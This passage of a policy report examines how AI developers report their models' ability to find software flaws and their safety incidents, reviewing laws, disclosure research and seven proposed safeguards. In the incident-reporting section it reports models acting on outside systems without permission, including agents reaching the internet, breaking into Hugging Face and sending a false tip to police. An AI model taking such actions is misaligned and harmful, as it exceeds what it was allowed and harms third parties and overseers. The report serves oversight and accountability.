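New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has happened. Penalties for failing to file reports or making false statements rise to $3 million after a first violation.

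In Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of meeting their duties under the AI Act. The code lists cyberattacks among the risks they must assess. Before selling one of the most advanced models, they must give the EU's AI Office a report on their tests and generally arrange an independent evaluation. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm:

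- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The AI Office can fine a developer for giving it misleading information, among other things. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for Google could exceed $10 billion. The full reports go to the office, not the public, so a hospital may never see them. The code has no general ban on misleading statements in a blog post.

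### Laws against misleading customers and investors

Older laws are more likely to cover an inflated count of flaws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their purchase. Sellers must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC considers the overall impression a claim gives, so accurate details in a technical post might not excuse a misleading launch statement. Competitors can also sue over false advertising.

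The FTC has used this power against a seller of AI security equipment. Evolv sold scanners to schools and said they could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing, and had raised alarms over laptops and binders. Evolv settled without paying a fine. It agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

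The case resembles that of a developer advertising how many flaws its model finds while saying little about false alarms. The scanner case was easier to prove because anyone could test a scanner by walking through it with a knife or a laptop.

To protect investors, securities law bans false statements of important facts. It also bans half-truths, which mislead people because of what they omit. Silence alone is usually not a violation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a pure omission does not break the main anti-fraud rule. A developer that never mentioned an incident might therefore avoid liability, but not if it had said that its models had never attacked a real system.

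The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors can then sue if the registration documents leave out important facts they were required to contain, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection that listed companies have for many predictions does not cover an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to describe its capabilities and incidents carefully in the documents for its share sale.

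The case against SolarWinds shows how uncertain enforcement can be. Russian hackers had used the company's software to break into US government agencies, and in 2023 the SEC, the US markets regulator, accused SolarWinds of overstating its security. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about how the company described the attack, but let the SEC pursue one about a security statement on its website. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

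| Law | Would it reach an inflated count of flaws? | Would it reach an omitted incident? | Has anyone enforced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Rarely; the ban covers catastrophic risk | Only the most serious kinds | No public case appears to exist |
| New York's RAISE Act | Rarely, for the same reason | Serious safety incidents, from 2027 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | If the developer gives the false count to the AI Office | Yes, if it is serious enough | Fines became possible in August 2026; none appears to be public |
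| US consumer protection law | Yes, if it could affect a purchase | If the silence makes another claim misleading | Yes, against other sellers of AI products such as Evolv |
| US securities law | Yes, if it matters to investors | If it creates a half-truth, or share-sale documents had to include it | Yes, against other companies, with mixed results |

No regulator or court appears to have penalised Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for a claim about how well a model can attack software. The Midas Project's two complaints that OpenAI broke California's law remain allegations.

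### The bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would create evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
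- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to make evaluators independent, because they would no longer need a developer's invitation. Its liability rule would give developers more reason both to prevent incidents and to hide them, but evaluators with access to a company's records would make incidents harder to hide. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

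Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. More evaluators could then start work quickly, but developers would be freer to choose lenient ones. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

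None of these proposals is law, and any bill Congress does not pass before its session ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

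## Which changes would make the reports harder to distort?

New laws on what AI developers say about attack capabilities may take years, but developers, testers and customers could act sooner. The simplest step would be for each developer to declare, beside every capability claim, that it also sells security products, but experiments suggest that this alone would do little good and might make the claims worse.

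### What happens when advisers declare a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested declarations of interest with jars of coins. Some students acted as advisers and could examine each jar closely. Others guessed the value of the coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the guesses were accurate. The other advisers earned more when the guesses were too high, and only some of their guessers received a note disclosing this.

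The six jars held $18.16 on average. Cain gives the full results in a dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which has the same title as the article.

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Declared conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error, high or low | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated most when the guessers knew about the conflict. They may have expected the guessers to discount their advice, or felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because high and low guesses cancelled out. Individual guesses were further from the truth.

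The students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes happened to be closer to the truth. A second experiment avoided this problem by using local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to disclose it suggested about $255,000. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations for the exaggeration in further experiments.

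Declarations work better when people can refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to be paid for accurate guesses or for high guesses by the people they advised. Without a declaration, 63 per cent chose to be paid for high guesses, which created a conflict of interest. When advisers had to declare their choice, that share fell to 33 per cent, and the share of guessers who got the right answer rose from 14 to 35 per cent.

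Other laboratory experiments favour declarations more, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of them made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Professional audiences may be better than students at allowing for conflicts of interest. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that the stock market seemed to recognise analysts' conflicts and discount their opinions. A bank with its own security researchers might discount a developer's claims in the same way, but a small hospital probably could not.

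Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cannot easily stop selling security, so a declaration from them resembles the coin experiment. Declarations should do more good when they come from assessors and partners, because an assessor can refuse shares in a developer and a partner can refuse free use of its model.

### Seven safeguards

Most of the safeguards below adapt rules from other fields. The table marks the parts that are new.

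| Safeguard | Distortion it targets | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A standard report | Impressive totals without the figures that qualify them | Reporting standards for other AI tests; the fields for software flaws are new |
| Registered tests | Picking the best of many results | Medical trials, and existing proposals for AI; the deadline for publishing results is new |
| Commitments with an opening date | Totals that outsiders cannot check | Anthropic's ledger; the final date and the penalty are new |
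| Outside severity ratings and no early publicity | Inflated ratings, and alarm before the facts | Critics of security marketing; the exact rule is new |
| Separate staff and a gap before product launches | Reports shaped to help sales | Rules for stock analysts; the 30-day gap is new |
| Early access for independent testers | Evidence mainly from people the developer chose | Proposals by academics and auditors; the reserved share of free usage is new |
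| A fixed clock for incidents | Late or missing reports of harm | EU and US reporting laws; the wider scope and the duty to search are new |

### A standard report for every capability claim

Whenever a developer announced how many flaws its model had found, it would publish seven facts in the same place:

- how many possible flaws the model flagged;
- what share reviewers checked, and who the reviewers were;
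- how they chose which flaws to check;
- how many were false positives;
- how many hours people spent on the search and the review;
- how much the developer spent on running the model;
- what an older model found in the same software on the same budget.

If the developer did not know a figure or wanted to withhold it, it would say so and explain why.

Existing standards address part of this problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), for example, covers what exactly a test measures and which claim it supports. In medicine, a standard introduced in 1996 and expanded in 2001 called for researchers to account for every participant in a clinical trial. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, checked 55 large heart trials for a diagram showing this information. The diagram appeared in 5 of the 30 trials published before 2000 and in 14 of the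 25 published later. Reporting improved a lot, but 11 of the later trials still lacked the diagram, so customers or publishers would probably have to insist on complete reports from AI developers.

The table below fills in the standard report from Anthropic's update of 22 May 2026. The first column of figures covers its scan of open-source projects, and the second covers the "more than ten thousand" serious flaws in its Glasswing partners' software.

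| Field | Open-source software | Partners' software |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged | 23,019, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical | **Blank** |
| Share checked, and by whom | 1,752 of the 6,202 (28%), mostly by six outside firms | **Blank** |
| How reviewers chose them | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| False positives | 165 of 1,752 (9.4%); another 493 were real but less severe | No figure; Cloudflare thought its rate was better than human testers' |
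| Human hours | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| Spending | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| Older model, same budget | **Blank** | No budgets; Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws as with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox |

Four of the seven fields are blank for the open-source total. For the partners' total, which was the update's most prominent number, five are blank and the other two are only partly filled in. Anthropic had published a few of the missing facts, such as the cost of its OpenBSD search, but not in the update.

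Filling the blanks need not cost much. If reviewers had checked 400 of the 6,202 flaws at random and confirmed 62.4 per cent as serious, the margin of error would have been

1.96 × √(0.624 × 0.376 / 400) ≈ 0.047

or about 5 percentage points. Anthropic could then have estimated the number of serious flaws to within about 300, with less than a quarter of the checks its reviewers actually made. Reviewers also check flaws in order to report them, so they have good reason to start with the most dangerous. They could still set aside a random 400 for the estimate.

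Running an older model on all 1,000-plus projects might double the cost. Running it on a random sample of 50 would add 5 per cent or less, if projects cost roughly the same to search, and should be enough to show a large difference between the models.

A developer could cheat on the comparison by giving the older model poor instructions. But older models are usually on general sale, as Opus 4.6 was, so outsiders could repeat the older model's half of the test if the developer published its method.

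### Registering tests before running them

A developer that tries its new model on many tests can publish the ones that went well. Suppose the model is no better than the old one, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a clear improvement by luck. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

To make its reports harder to distort, a developer would file a dated plan with an outside body before testing. The plan would specify the model version, the target software, the number of attempts, the budget and the definition of success. The developer would publish every planned result, including failures, within 90 days of finishing the test, and label any other results as exploratory. The outside body could keep a plan sealed if attackers could learn from it where to look for vulnerabilities.

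The heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed show how much registration might matter. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 (57 per cent) found a benefit on their main measure. All 25 later trials were registered in advance, and only 2 (8 per cent) did.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to stand out, and the government funder had become more involved in running the trials. But 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main one. If those researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, they might have reported almost as many successes as before.

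Registration is also practical for AI. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its plan on 25 March and then applied it to six models released later. It studies p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that fixes the exact prompts and requires researchers to disclose their pilot runs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and gives full credit only if they also say whether they registered this in advance.

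*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that registration can lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it.

A developer could test its model in private, then register only the tests it expected to pass. Disclosing pilot runs offers little protection if nobody can check the disclosure. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could compare a registered plan with the company's records, if their terms allowed it.

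### Commitments that must open on a fixed date

A cryptographic fingerprint lets a developer prove later that it already had a report, but only if it publishes the report. In its May update, Anthropic promised "much more detail" once users had widely installed the patches, but gave no date. Its ledger of fingerprints does have deadlines, but they can be extended, and some entries were still sealed after 90 days.

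A stricter rule would give each fingerprint an opening date no more than 180 days after the developer published it. The developer could extend this deadline once, by 90 days, if the software's maintainer or a coordination centre such as CERT/CC agreed that users needed longer. A finding still sealed after the deadline would no longer count towards the developer's public total.

This rule would let the developer keep the details of an unpatched flaw secret for as long as users were in danger, but the developer could not keep citing the flaw as evidence of its model's skill.

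The developer could also publish two fingerprints for each flaw, one for a short summary and one for the technical details, and then reveal the summary first. Because a short summary is easier to guess, the developer would need to add a long random number to the summary file before making its fingerprint.

Google's Project Zero publishes early notices of the flaws it reports, which is a partial precedent. No one has yet measured well whether dated commitments make totals more accurate. The main drawbacks would be the staff time needed to open thousands of reports and some loss of credit for real discoveries.

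That loss may seem unfair, since a developer cannot make a slow maintainer write a patch. The developer could still list its expired findings separately, with the reason for each. Readers could then see, for example, that 600 of the 1,000 flaws it reported were open to inspection, and decide how much to trust its claims about the other 400.

### Outside ratings, and no campaign before a patch

Whoever finds a flaw has a reason to rate it as serious, and Claude rated flaws as serious far more often than the software's maintainers did. The finder should therefore publish its own severity rating only after the maintainer or another outsider has also rated the flaw. If the ratings differ, the announcement should give both, along with the conditions an attacker would need. If an announcement covers many flaws, outsiders could rate a random sample.

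The finder would also wait until users could install a patch before briefing journalists or publishing a name, logo, website or countdown for the flaw. If attackers were already using the flaw, the finder could issue a plain warning with instructions for reducing the danger.

This rule would have stopped SerNet from promoting Badlock three weeks before anyone could judge it. It would have allowed the name Heartbleed, which came out on the same day as the patch. It would also have allowed Java4Shell's name and comparison with Log4Shell, but Calif would have needed a second opinion on its rating of 9.2.

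Shah's two tests, whether attackers can exploit a flaw easily and whether they can do so on a mass scale, could help finders decide how much publicity to seek after the flaw is patched. He thinks Log4Shell, React2Shell and WP2Shell deserved a general alarm because they met both tests. Finders could apply the tests without adding work for maintainers, but outside ratings would give more work to maintainers who already have too many reports.

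Outsiders can also misjudge severity, as Heartbleed's modest score showed, and a maintainer may want to play down a flaw in its own product. Publishing the finder's rating and the outside rating, with reasons for each, would at least show administrators that the two disagreed and let the finder explain why it thought the lower score was wrong.

### Keeping the people who report away from the people who sell

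Separating advice from sales has a mixed record, and whether it works often depends on the exceptions. In 1997, Taiwan began to bar doctors from selling the drugs they prescribed, but it exempted clinics with their own pharmacy and a licensed pharmacist. Chen, Gertler and Yang (2013), in *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership*, estimate that owning a pharmacy led doctors to prescribe 7.6 per cent more drugs.

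The rule reduced drug spending at clinics without a pharmacy. But nearly 40 per cent of the clinics that had no pharmacy then opened one, and doctors ordered more of the tests the rule did not cover. Chen and colleagues concluded that the policy failed to control drug costs overall.

An AI developer could use a similar loophole. Claude Security comes with Anthropic's general subscription for large organisations, so a rule that covered only separately sold security products might not apply to it.

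Stock analysts provide a more encouraging example. In the 1990s, banks often published favourable research on companies that paid them for other services. In 2003, US regulators punished 12 large banks and made them separate their analysts from the bankers who served those clients. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) compares analysts whose bank did business with a company to others covering the same company. At the 12 banks, the bias towards clients fell by as much as 81 per cent. At other banks it stayed strong, even though new industry rules applied to them too.

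The 12 banks had received penalties and had more to fear from a second offence, so the study cannot show how much separation alone would have achieved. Larocque also found that the remaining bias at these banks came only from analysts hired before the settlement, which suggests a lasting change in hiring, training or culture.

Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, studied analysts' forecasts instead of their recommendations. They found that the typical forecast bias almost disappeared after the settlement and that the results were similar for all analysts. The two studies disagree about how widely the improvement spread, perhaps because they measured different things.

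The reforms also had drawbacks. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2016) reports that many leading analysts left after the 12 banks could no longer tie analysts' pay to banking revenue. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that recommendations became less informative overall. Analysts with a conflict no longer gave more favourable ratings than other analysts, but were still reluctant to give unfavourable ones. Separation at AI developers might likewise reduce exaggeration more than it reduces silence about bad results.

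Banks eventually persuaded regulators that the strictest rules went too far. The banks complained that a banker could not even ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). The SEC agreed to end the remaining special restrictions (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a court has since approved this.

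A general rule still bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. Cook says in *Time to Move On* that the rule covers more than 250 firms beyond those in the settlement. He runs FINRA, which wrote the rule, so he has a stake in defending it.

AI developers could adopt a similar rule. Sales and marketing staff would not see drafts of capability reports, choose the tests or influence the researchers' pay, but ordinary factual questions would be allowed. For 30 days after publishing a finding, the developer would not launch or advertise a paid product that protects against the danger described. The rule would cover general models and subscriptions as well as security products.

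Anthropic's May update and OpenAI's August announcement would both have broken this rule, because each promoted paid security products alongside its findings.

The 30-day gap is a judgement, but finance has used comparable ones. According to Mondaq, US rules once stopped the lead banks in a company's first share sale from publishing research on the company for 40 days, and other participating firms for 25. JD Supra reports that regulators later cut both periods to 10 days.

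The developer could offer the protection free during the one-month gap, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for some users. This would address a possible objection that defenders cannot wait a month for protection when attackers need only hours. Danger that urgent would probably justify giving the protection away for a month.

Many researchers at AI developers own shares in their employer, so they would still gain from an impressive claim. No internal rule can fully remove that interest, which is one reason to have outside testers as well.

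### Early access for testers who can publish failures

Independent testers would get the same version of a restricted model as the developer's first commercial partners, on the same day. An outside body would choose the testers and reserve at least 1 per cent of the developer's free usage for their work. They could publish any result, including failures, without the developer's approval. The developer could ask them to withhold only details of unpatched flaws and ways around its safeguards.

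Schneier and Lie have called for funded access for academics, and Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders define their own measures instead of only confirming the developer's. FINRA considers financial research independent if its author has no relationship with the distributor that is likely to affect the content, and decides the content without the distributor's help. Partners who publicly praise a model would not meet that standard if they also resell it. Partners who praise a model should declare any investment, resale agreement or free usage beside their praise.

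Outside testers can add information missing from a developer's own reports. The UK's AI Security Institute and curl's maintainers both published limits of Mythos Preview that Anthropic left out of its May update.

A 1 per cent share of the $100 million in free usage promised for Project Glasswing would be worth $1 million, enough to pay for at least 50 searches like the one of OpenBSD. The testers would also need money for salaries, preferably from governments or donors.

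Giving more people access increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse the model. This is a serious concern, because an unauthorised group reportedly got into Mythos Preview in April. But ten testers would be a small addition to the roughly 200 organisations Anthropic had admitted or invited by June. The testers who posed the greatest risk could work on machines the developer controlled, provided the developer could not block their results.

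A tester might still stay quiet, hoping to receive the next model. The outside body should therefore decide who gets access to each model, and the developer should be able to exclude a tester only for a security breach.

### A fixed clock for incidents

Existing laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but many would not cover a false police tip or a minor break-in. A wider rule would apply whenever a model acted on an outside system without permission. The developer would tell those affected within 72 hours of finding out and publish a short notice within 15 days. The notice would give the dates of the event, the first warning, the discovery and the message to those affected.

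These deadlines would do little about incidents the developer had not noticed. The developer would therefore also have to search its records within 14 days of any test in which a model attacked software or could reach outside systems. This would include tests that were supposed to be offline, because a faulty connection caused several of the 2026 incidents.

Applying the rule to those incidents gives the following dates. It assumes that each search would have found the problem.

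| Incident | Deadline under the rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | Found by mid-May | Found on 24 July |
| Google's incidents in Irregular's tests | Public by mid-August, counting from Irregular's warning | Public on 18 September |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | Police told by 4 August | Police told on 7 October |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Public by 4 August, counting from the day OpenAI made the link | Public on 21 July |

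OpenAI would have met the deadline for reporting the Hugging Face attack. But around 26 May, its staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. If the deadline had been counted from then, OpenAI would have had to publish a notice by 10 June, a month before the attack. Writing the notice might have made managers take the earlier warning more seriously.

There is little evidence yet on how well deadlines for reporting incidents work for AI, because the laws that set them are new. Searching for incidents seems manageable for a large developer. Anthropic's first search found three incidents within about a day, although its later searches covered far more material.

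A fixed reporting deadline can discourage a developer from looking for problems, because finding one creates a duty to report it. The duty to search reduces this risk, and embedded assessors could check whether the developer had searched. Deadlines also lead to mistakes in early accounts, so the first notice should give only dates and known facts, and the developer should clearly mark any later corrections.

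### Which safeguards should come first?

Nobody has tested these safeguards on AI developers, so the ranking below rests on judgement. Changes rank higher if they would make a large difference and could start now.

| Rank | Safeguard | Likely effect | Ease | Who could adopt it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard report | Large | Easy | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in their next announcements |
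| 2 | Fixed clock for incidents | Large | Fairly easy | Developers, and testing firms such as Irregular through their contracts |
| 3 | Early access for independent testers | Large | Moderate | Developers, with governments or donors paying the testers |
| 4 | Registered tests | Moderate to large | Moderate | Developers, with their embedded assessors holding the plans |
| 5 | Commitments with an opening date | Moderate | Easy for Anthropic, harder for the others | Anthropic, by changing the rules of its ledger |
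| 6 | Outside ratings and no early publicity | Moderate | Fairly easy | Developers and finders such as Calif; journalists could refuse early briefings |
| 7 | Separate staff and a gap before launches | Possibly large | Hard | Developers' boards |

Separating staff comes last among these safeguards, even though the evidence from the 12 banks is some of the best for any of them. Those banks had regulators watching them and had already been punished for breaking the rules. New rules did little at the banks that had not been punished, and an AI developer that separated its staff voluntarily would be in a similar position. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the sales team had seen a draft, but they could easily spot a blank field in a standard report.

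The first safeguard also depends least on the developers' goodwill, because customers can ask for it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of buying AI systems, and public hospitals could require the standard report in the same way. A group of hospitals negotiating a large contract could ask each bidder to complete the seven fields, and disregard the flaw count of any bidder that refused.
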